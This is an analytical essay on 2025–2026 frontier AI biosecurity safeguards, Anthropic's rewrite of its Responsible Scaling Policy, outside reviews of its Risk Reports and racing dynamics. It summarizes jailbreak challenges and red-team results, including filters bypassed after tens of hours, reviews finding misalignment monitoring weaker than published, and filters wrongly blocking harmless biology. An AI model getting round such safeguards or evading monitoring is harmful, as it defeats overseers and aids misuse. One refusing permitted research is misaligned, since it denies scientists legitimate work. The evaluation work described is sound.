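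| August 1 | Google DeepMind | Says Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached an early warning threshold and adds safeguards |
| August 20 | xAI | Describes filters for biological and chemical weapons on Grok 4 |

The June entry comes from OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), which also said o3 already had initial versions of the company's full set of safeguards. These included monitoring, human review, account bans and protection of the model weights.

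Anthropic has a better claim to have led on the published method. It released research on its classifiers in January 2025, before OpenAI launched its monitor, and then challenged the public to defeat them. However, OpenAI described its monitor as similar to one it had built for image generation, and did not list Anthropic's classifier research among its references. OpenAI may have learned from that research, but its own account suggests that it built on internal work.

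Developers that publish their models' weights could copy much less of what Anthropic did. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifiers and retrain it to stop refusing. Anthropic noted that a model with public weights might be unable to pass the attack tests that ASL-3 requires. Meta had released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had also released those of its R1 model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of what developers had disclosed by July, listed no biological or chemical testing for R1. These companies could still remove dangerous material from their training data, as OpenAI did for o3, but classifiers would protect only the copies they ran themselves.

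### Imitation or similar test results

Within about ten weeks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decided to add safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that their models had dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic could not rule out that its model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card acknowledged that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) called for further study of whether the model had reached a critical level.

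Similar test results are a good explanation for this timing. The companies were improving their models at about the same rate and relied on some of the same outsiders. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, advised Anthropic on likely attacks, supplied virology questions that OpenAI and Google used, and tested ChatGPT Agent. The British government's AI Security Institute examined an early version of the o3 safeguards and, according to a later account by OpenAI, began a continuing program of test attacks on the company's biological safeguards in May. A company would have received much the same warnings from these tests and advisers even if it had never heard of ASL-3.

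There is also some evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI. ChatGPT Agent was only a small advance on o3 in biology. It scored no higher than earlier models on OpenAI's virology test, and SecureBio found it roughly as capable as o3 except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. Yet OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July, after placing o3 below High in April. Anthropic's decision in May may have made it easier for OpenAI to do this without proof that the model had reached that level. But OpenAI had also spent those months improving its safeguards on o3, so the High designation would have been less disruptive by July.

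The companies' tests also look alike. Anthropic had searched for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions, by challenging people to get answers to eight dangerous questions. It paid up to $26,000 for such jailbreaks. OpenAI's bounty program asked invited researchers to get through a "ladder" of steps with a single jailbreak. OpenAI may have borrowed this design from Anthropic, although it is a fairly natural way to look for universal jailbreaks.

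Google's and xAI's steps are harder to connect to Anthropic. Google's framework had included early warning tests since 2024, and xAI based its filters on its own framework's list of critical steps toward a weapon. By then, other companies had OpenAI as an example as well as Anthropic. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT Agent industry-leading and a possible model for other developers.

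The shared evidence therefore explains the timing of the companies' actions better than imitation does. Anthropic more plausibly influenced how they acted, especially their willingness to treat doubt as enough reason for stronger safeguards.

### How strong the safeguards were

In June 2025, an OpenAI representative told Axios that safeguards against biological misuse needed "near perfection". The published results fall short of that, and the companies measured different things.

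| Company and test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: public challenge with eight questions on chemical weapons | Of 339 people who got past the first question, 4 answered all eight | Used earlier classifiers, not the ones on Claude Opus 4 |
| Anthropic: 10,000 automated attacks based on 25 biology questions | Blocked 99.7% | Used known jailbreak methods |
| OpenAI: replay of 309 unsafe conversations with o3 and o4-mini | Caught 305, or 98.7% | Attackers could not adapt after being blocked |
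| OpenAI: difficult examples for ChatGPT Agent's monitor | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content | Included attacks chosen because they had beaten an earlier version |
| xAI: thousands of requests for help with crimes, with jailbreaks added | Grok 4 answered 1% or fewer | Covered many kinds of crime, and another AI model graded the answers |

The later test was deliberately harder, so the fall from 98.7% to 83.8% does not mean that OpenAI's safeguards got worse. Besides using the monitor, OpenAI had trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse dangerous requests, and that training alone produced safe responses to 88% of the hardest prompts from biology experts.

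Anthropic published the most informative evidence on how much work an attack takes. The four people who got the model to answer every question in its challenge needed an average of 50 hours, and none needed fewer than 33. Their methods usually made the model's answers less detailed. But Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warned that the classifiers it would use in its products might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller and aimed to block fewer harmless requests. The company expected highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable because an attacker would need help for weeks and the company expected to block each jailbreak quickly.

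OpenAI gave outside testers more help, letting the AI Security Institute read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy text, which ordinary users cannot see. The institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched them all. Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these problems or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, another safety organization, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three partial weaknesses. It judged ChatGPT Agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested similarly.

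AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent assessment, rated OpenAI's training and monitor moderately robust. It pointed out that the published results didn't show how hard it would be to find new weaknesses after OpenAI had fixed the known ones. Anthropic's early results have the same limitation.

Google DeepMind listed broadly similar measures, including monitoring, account restrictions and jailbreak tests, but its summary gave no success rates. It rated its protection of the model's weights at the second of five levels on RAND's scale. RAND defines that level as protection against professional but opportunistic attackers, whereas Anthropic designed ASL-3 to resist organized criminals and terrorist groups as well.

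xAI added its filters after measuring very strong biological knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of questions correctly on a difficult virology test, compared with 22% for human experts. The card shows that filters existed in all of xAI's products, but its figures for refusals do not show how well the filters worked against a skilled biologist.

OpenAI's safeguards appear to have been comparable to Anthropic's by July 2025. The evidence on Google's and xAI's safeguards is too limited to rank them.

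### Harmless biology that the filters block

Biologists who study vaccines or dangerous viruses often ask the same questions as someone planning an attack. A stricter filter therefore stops more legitimate research as well as more misuse.

In an experiment on repairing its classifiers, Anthropic retrained one on variations of known jailbreaks, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions that the classifier wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. That error rate is high for a working scientist, although the questions were unusually advanced and the company said it had substantially reduced such errors before release.

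In OpenAI's difficult test, about 35% of the content that the monitor flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted this to catch more dangerous content. The test included many borderline cases, so the figure does not measure how often ordinary users were wrongly blocked. Expert testers also reported 25 cases in which ChatGPT Agent seemed too cautious about safe biology. Google DeepMind found that Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests, but did not say how many of these concerned biology.

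Under a broad written rule, OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent in 2025 never to give detailed, practical help on biology that could be used for good or harm, even though such help can be useful for vaccine research. Anthropic described its classifiers as narrow. Both companies offered exemptions to users they had vetted, which eases the restrictions for established institutions but does little for a student or small laboratory that cannot get approval.

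### What lasted into 2026

The main safeguards stayed in place after the first launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card treated the company's next major reasoning model as High in biology too. Google DeepMind's measures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were still active in Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (September 2025) again reported that the model answered almost no harmful requests, but refusal rates do not show whether the separate biological filters remained.

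OpenAI also began to treat scientists differently from the general public. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered to pay for access by trusted developers working in areas such as early outbreak detection. Separate access for scientists may reduce wrongful blocks better than a looser filter for everyone, provided that the vetting is sound.

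*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October 21 post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer, including its strict biological safeguards. Amodei said that biologists joke about these safeguards and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic, which implies that those rivals offer more permissive models.

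Amodei, who was defending the race to the top, named no rival and gave no figure for lost sales. In February, Anthropic had described the costs of ASL-3 to the company as reasonable. The two statements could both be true if the filters had since become stricter or biology customers had become more valuable, but Amodei did not explain the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of the company, accepted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that what he called "crazy aggressive bio filtering" had a substantial cost.

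If Amodei is right, Anthropic passes the test of keeping a practice after it becomes expensive. But his statement is in tension with his view that customers push rivals to improve, because some customers appear to be rewarding the company with the weaker restrictions. That need not make anyone less safe, since a rival may be blocking the same dangerous requests with fewer mistakes. Outsiders cannot tell whether a rival is more accurate or only more permissive without tests that measure both dangerous answers and wrongful blocks on the same questions.

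### Evidence of danger that stayed ambiguous

In February 2026 Anthropic described its inconclusive biology results as a "zone of ambiguity" that had weakened its case to other companies and governments. Its rivals' results were just as hard to interpret. Even the older GPT-4o scored above the average human expert on OpenAI's virology test, so a high score no longer showed that a model was newly dangerous. xAI said its high scores indicated greater ability to help with weapons, "not necessarily increased risk", and rated Grok 4's overall risk with safeguards as low.

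OpenAI also tested people without a biology background on questions about making two biological agents, first with search engines and other ordinary resources and then with ChatGPT Agent. The average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% for one agent and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% for the other. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, and the safeguards in the version participants used may have lowered their scores.

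Seven specialists who tried a version without refusals were more worried. They found its knowledge close to an expert's and thought it could cut days of research to minutes. But they found errors that could set back a partly trained person by months, and thought beginners would still need laboratory skills.

A company can reasonably act on ambiguous evidence when it bears most of the burden itself, but it is harder to ask competitors or legislators to accept the same burden without stronger proof. OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless added safeguards voluntarily while they were still in doubt. The ambiguity left each company free to decide how strict to be, and it gave Anthropic little basis for insisting that a more permissive rival was taking an unacceptable risk.

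Amodei made a stronger claim in his October post than Anthropic had made in February. He wrote that the company had seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people with biology, and that it had blocked possible attempts to use the models for biological weapons. The blocked attempts are evidence that some people may want such help, but they don't show how much closer to a weapon Claude would have brought them.

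## The 2026 removal of the commitment to pause alone

Anthropic added its biological safeguards in 2025 while continuing to build new models. The next thresholds in its policy called for protections that it did not expect to have in time, so following the policy would probably have required a long pause. Version 3.0 of the RSP removed the commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, before Anthropic had concluded that any of its models had crossed those thresholds. The change is the clearest test so far of whether the policy restrains Anthropic when following it would require a large sacrifice.

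### What the earlier versions promised

Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, required Anthropic to show that a new model was well below each threshold. If Anthropic could not show this for a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

The policy set two thresholds for automated research. If a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the main dangers from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. If a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, Anthropic needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic also expected to need ASL-4 protections for models that substantially helped a state's weapons program, but it had not yet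 written those standards.

The promise had an exception, which grew over time, and well before 2026 a careless rival could have released Anthropic from the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, traces the exception's history. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From version 2.0 it could lower its safeguards whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

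Anthropic had also relaxed some requirements shortly before it had to meet them. According to the change log in version 3.4, in March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On May 14, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Until then, the only insiders it did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the threat from amateur weapon-makers depended on many people reaching an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give them that access. The argument is reasonable, but the timing suggests that Anthropic was also fitting the standard to what it could achieve.

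### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Danger | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0: Anthropic's own plan | Version 3.0: recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making weapons | ASL-3 protections | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
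| Expert teams making new weapons | ASL-4 protections expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3-strength protections for more kinds of use, and policy proposals for governments | A similar argument covering well-funded attackers, probably with security near the fourth of RAND's five levels |
| Sabotage by AI | No separate threshold | Public reports on capabilities, behavior, monitoring and overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out such sabotage |
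| Automated AI research | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case at the lower threshold; at least ASL-4 security at the higher one | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests and Risk Reports | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and misaligned models, probably with security near RAND's fourth level |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry on novices and sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. For automated research, it promises only to try to lead the industry in reducing risk. The rewrite also removed the lower research threshold and the accompanying duty to produce an affirmative case. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with its ongoing assessment of cyberattacks, without explaining why.

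They also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and must raise them only if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Suppose that Anthropic and a less careful rival both have models that dramatically accelerate AI research, and Anthropic cannot yet stop a state from stealing its weights. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to stop unless it invoked the policy's exception and pressed the US government to regulate. Under version 3.0, it can continue without invoking an exception, provided that it publishes a Risk Report that acknowledges the danger and explains why the benefits justify it. If the explanation depends partly on how dangerous rivals' models already are, the report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

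### The three scenarios involving competitors

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains Anthropic's remaining explicit promises to delay. These promises depend on evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether they apply.

"Anthropic in the lead" is the promise to delay development if Anthropic alone has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold. To show that the promise applied, Anthropic would have to know that several secretive rivals were not about to build such a model.

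Even Anthropic's own position is hard to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. It judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the research threshold. If outside experts with special access cannot determine how capable Anthropic's models are, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased ones.

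"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers the opposite situation, in which others are ahead on safety. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. A single careless or uncommunicative company would keep the promise from applying. If all the leaders were careful and shared their evidence, though, it could still be useful because it would stop Anthropic from undercutting them.

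"General upleveling" is easier to trigger. It applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection against one of its priority risks, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost. The model does not have to be highly capable. For example, OpenAI's August monitoring system, which inspects a model's internal activity during research, would qualify if it worked much better than Anthropic's and cost no more to copy. Anthropic would then have to follow its competitor in the race to the top by making a significant effort to catch up, but it would not necessarily have to delay anything.

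None of these promises covers a close race with a careless rival, the situation that most worried supporters and critics of the RSP in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the appendix was meant to signal intentions, and that both its benefits and its drawbacks were "pretty low."

### The amendments from April to July

On April 2, Anthropic added that the appendix did not prevent it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider pausing" development or deployment in those circumstances too, to make its models safer. It called most of the changes in that version clarifications. The addition leaves the decision to the company, which used that discretion in late November to pause the general release of new advanced models.

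Later in April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside review. The trust can now request a review of any Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. This strengthens oversight because the trustees have no financial stake in the company.

In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new weapons. To meet it, a model must now be able to replace scarce specialists, whereas significant help used to be enough. But the threshold now includes weapons about as destructive as COVID-19. The February wording covered only far more destructive ones.

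The July version narrowed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of progress but slower growth in computing power canceled out the gain. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and in this case AI might simply keep improving at a steady pace. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." Because the threshold also triggers mandatory outside review and the promise to delay when in the lead, narrowing it weakens both.

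Anthropic also narrowed the group of employees entitled to read an unredacted Risk Report, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200 people. In return, it must disclose every redaction in the public version.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky judged the old policy by three goals he had for it in 2023. He wanted it to make companies build safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to encourage agreement about the risks. He told his critics that a voluntary pause was never a core goal.

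He thinks the policy worked well on jailbreaks. Besides building a good classifier, engineers had to fit it into Anthropic's products and keep it cheap to run. Others had to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on their own platforms used the same protections. The RSP gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a reason to coordinate all these tasks. The published report on the safeguards also helped, because when staff wanted to change a protection, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

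In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka questioned how much protection this work had provided. He believed that jailbreaking any model took roughly 10 hours of effort, a small obstacle to anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. But his example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. A member of the team behind the example replied that they had later bypassed the biological filters too, in about 40 hours of work, and that the exploit they reported no longer worked. Another commenter added that an attacker who has to send many requests is easier to catch. The safeguards therefore slow attackers down and make them easier to detect, which has some value even if a determined group could still get through.

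Karnofsky was less sure about security. Some staff thought ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from skilled employees who were authorized to use them, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without its new limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

The next level was much harder to meet. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that protecting the weights from states by then would require a pause, "potentially for years", or something close to one. The requirement did not create the urgency that ASL-3 had. Teams could gamble on long shots, or improve security gradually and hope that the deadline was far away. He compared this with a five-kilometer race, in which a runner gets a better time by aiming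 for a personal record than for a world record.

He also doubted that a pause by one company would persuade anyone. He expected the evidence of danger to stay ambiguous for a long time. A company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and its rivals might find it easier to raise money and hire. He did not rule out a later pause, but he had little confidence that anyone could specify in advance when it would be wise.

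His argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. A company that must stop when it finds a dangerous capability has a strong reason not to find one, and Karnofsky had felt that pressure himself. He predicted that Anthropic would assess its models more honestly once an unfavorable finding no longer had such serious consequences. Anthropic's statement in November that it had met the research threshold is some evidence for this. However, the company made that statement in an amended prospectus, where misleading statements can bring legal liability, and only days after METR's review.

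The same reasoning would count against almost any safety rule with serious consequences. Other industries often solve this problem by having an independent party make the finding, and that approach would have let Anthropic keep the penalty. Karnofsky thought outside review was too new for a firm commitment at lower capability levels. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic would have little recourse if the reviewer treated it unfairly in public. It was also hard to find qualified organizations without social or financial ties to the company's employees.

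### Whether a promise that can change is a constraint

The critics' complaint is partly about honesty. Anthropic employees had repeatedly told Habryka that the RSP was binding. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added that none of them had said the promise applied only if other companies adopted similar policies. He argued that Anthropic could have written that condition down if it had meant it.

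His broader point was that a pause depended mostly on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea, because they would change the policy if they did not. In reply to the idea that Anthropic could revise its commitments at any time, Karnofsky pointed out that he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025. A year-long process does constrain a company, since it gives employees and trustees time to object, but this one ended before the old promise could delay a model. The promise failed the test that older industries suggest, because Anthropic withdrew it when it was about to become a serious burden. The ASL-3 safeguards have done better, since the company has kept them despite their commercial cost.

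Karnofsky did not want to wait until the last moment, because he thought this would send rivals a much worse signal than a considered revision. He also rejected keeping the old policy and invoking its exception when necessary. He expected that doing so would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that companies can scrap commitments that become inconvenient.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to view it more favorably. In their view, Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last option because they valued honesty about the company's constraints over a promise it would not keep in practice. They were also less worried than other critics about losing the promise to pause, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would act on it. They still expected the change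 to make Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have attracted intense scrutiny and perhaps regulators, whereas acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report would cause less of a reaction.

They also named some promises that Anthropic could easily have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. The need to keep up with competitors does not explain why the company left these out. They also pointed out that Anthropic's own argument implied pushing harder for regulation, but the company did not fully adopt that conclusion. Later in 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing, which partly answered this criticism.

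### What the Risk Reports and outside reviews revealed

Anthropic sought outside review before its policy required it. METR examined the automated-research section of the first Risk Report, from February. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on unpublished evidence, including an internal critique of the report and the results of monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review and a version updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

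In August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which was 186 pages long. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company had also revised its assessment of the danger from known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A gap of that length must have begun while the old policy was in force, so that policy's stricter promise had not prevented it.

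Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* listed other lapses that Anthropic's report covered. The company had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run, and in one case it had given unmonitored, unrestricted agents access to sensitive resources. These admissions make the reports more than advertising, but disclosure was a limited restraint because nothing in the policy required the company to slow down when its risk estimate rose.

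In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which was less reassuring than Anthropic's own rating. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples withheld from the public, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

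This finding is serious because Anthropic keeps building more capable models. If the models are safe mainly because they cannot yet do enough harm, each improvement weakens the case for their safety. Anthropic accepts in its policy that an early safety argument may depend heavily on limited capabilities, and it expects developers to need stronger evidence as risk becomes harder to rule out. Version 2.2 would have required the company to show that it had reduced such risks to acceptable levels once a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Under the new policy, a critical review damages Anthropic's reputation but does not require it to stop.

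The October review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A veto would still be unacceptable in a mandatory review, because the policy lets mandatory reviewers publish anything except confidential information. No mandatory review was due, because Anthropic had not yet declared that its models were past the research threshold. The terms had improved by November, when METR had extensive access to unpublished data for its review of automated research. Anthropic could redact only nonpublic information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material was important.

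### The example for rivals

Karnofsky had thought that in a race to the top, companies would compete on the wording of their policies, and that better wording would then improve their behavior. He now expects companies with committed employees to do useful things beyond what their written policies require, and other companies to feel pressure to match the ones outsiders can see. On this view, it matters little that Anthropic could satisfy its new policy with a superficial Risk Report, because rivals would be compared with the detailed ones it publishes. He conceded that the amount of pressure would depend on how worried people were about AI.

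This may better explain how practices spread, but it drops much of what made the RSP different from ordinary good practice. A rival can publish an equally long report without accepting any limit on what it builds. Williams and Freund feared that companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, particularly those to pause deployment, without adding anything in return.

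Anthropic's two closest rivals did not follow it in the months after the change. Google DeepMind revised its framework in April 2026 and kept its rule against releasing a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. As of August, OpenAI's framework still required a halt, and the company paused part of its work. For six months, OpenAI's written promise to stop was firmer than Anthropic's, although Anthropic had introduced such promises. Both rivals already had clauses that let them relax some safeguards in response to competitors, so Anthropic had moved closer to them in that respect.

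Outside review shows some movement in the other direction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the assessment period began on February 16, eight days before version 3.0 took effect, and the companies took part at the same time in a project METR ran, so they were not copying Anthropic's new policy.

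Public Risk Reports from rivals would be a better sign of imitation. In March, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave as structured an explanation of its decisions to proceed as Anthropic did. But they also observed that much of the same information appears in the quarterly risk reports that California requires and in the safety reports expected under the European code of practice, so rivals that begin to publish something similar may be responding to those rules.

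## Whether a developer must lead to influence others

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone partly because it thought a company that stopped would fall behind and could no longer do useful safety research. It had once been content to follow, and in 2022 it held back its first Claude partly to avoid starting a race. By November 2026 it led the capability rankings, and Amodei was arguing that a leading company has more power to improve its rivals.

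### The 2024 dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024 and said they set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks." The launch angered some people in AI safety, who believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier forward.

Nobody produced a written promise of this kind. The RSP then in force required safeguards to keep pace with capabilities, but it did not prohibit Anthropic from releasing the best model on the market. The evidence for a promise came from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, an investor in the company, had the impression from Amodei that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch." The writer Gwern recalled that, when he discussed the subject with Amodei in late October 2022, he understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier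 for research, release only its second-best ones, and wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

According to Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, the company's staff used to talk about choosing release dates carefully and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research, but these were thoughts about strategy, not commitments. He attributed the belief that Anthropic had made a promise to honest miscommunication, which got worse as people repeated it to one another.

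Two people separately recalled much the same policy, and Anthropic's behavior until then had fit it, since Claude 2 was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Amodei therefore probably did describe an intention to stay behind, even if he never meant it as a promise. When someone later asked, Anthropic said that it had no policy against releasing models well beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. Some users doubted that lead, because Claude 3 did little better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

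There was less doubt by November 2026. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, five more than OpenAI's previous best. At the recent rate of progress, five points is about four months' improvement. But OpenAI's next model roughly tied the record about a week later.

### Why a company might want the lead

The oldest reason for a developer to lead is to do safety research on the strongest models. This research requires access to the models more than ownership of them, and access has become easier to get. METR has examined unpublished evidence about Anthropic's models, and outside evaluators have begun working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer can still do things that outsiders cannot, such as changing how it trains its next model, but it doesn't have to be in first place to do them.

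A lead could also give a developer more time for safety work. The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in *Against SURA*, an essay opposing the view that careful companies should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that one will happen. He therefore wants to preserve a fallback plan, in which safety-minded companies reach powerful AI well before their rivals, use the lead to make it safer, and release it at the last possible moment. Mowshowitz rejected much of the essay but agreed that people should prepare in case a global pause fails.

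Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this fallback is much the same as an openly nationalistic race. In both cases, people who consider themselves the good side speed up a technology they believe is dangerous so that they will have it first. The fallback also requires a long lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous critique, argued that Anthropic is in practice following a plan of this kind and will probably have less than a month of lead to use. Amodei denies that his strategy is to finish first. If CA23's estimate is right, though, a company that races to gain time for safety research may lose more time by speeding up the field than it gains.

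In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving proposed a different way to use a strong position. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI would stop its capability research on terms it defines, move the staff to alignment and product work, and start training again if nobody followed. The company would lose some of its lead, but the temporary pause would also show how much influence it has.

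Money and political standing are further reasons to lead. CA23 conceded that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. Governments consult the companies that build the technology, but they do not listen only to the leader. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported that the six companies that signed the White House accord on September 29, 2026 included Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies can also use political access for their own benefit. Experts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to win public favor and set the terms of their own safety rules.

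The remaining reason, influence on rivals, matters most to the race to the top. In October 2026 Amodei wrote that the forces behind it are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, and he made a similar claim about the leading company in his November essay. One plausible mechanism is that a rival that loses candidates and customers to the market leader has more reason to ask why than one that loses a few to a struggling competitor.

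Anthropic's history gives only limited support to the claim that a developer must lead to influence others. The RSP was its clearest success in setting an example, and OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, when Anthropic's best public model was still weaker than OpenAI's. Anthropic had also drawn attention to interpretability before it led in capabilities. These cases suggest that a company needs to be a serious competitor, but not that it needs to be first.

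### Influence without a frontier model

METR and the UK AI Security Institute have changed what the leading developers do without ever selling a frontier model. METR originated the framework behind the RSP and later assessed four leading developers together. The institute's test attacks led OpenAI to fix weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. Neither body had to win customers from the companies it influenced, and because neither was a competitor, each could work with all of them.

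METR and the institute had limited influence. METR's framework remained a proposal until Anthropic adopted it, and METR's access still depends on the companies' consent. The institute has government backing, which a private group could not easily reproduce. Only a developer can show that a practice is compatible with running a successful AI company, by adopting it and staying in business.

DuPont is a better precedent for Amodei. It was a dominant CFC producer, and its support for limits broke the industry's united opposition. A small producer's support would probably have done less. A large company may therefore matter most when governments are deciding on rules that its rivals oppose. But METR's record suggests that a good proposal and one willing developer can be enough to invent a safety practice, test it and persuade companies to try it.

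### A model of racing teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

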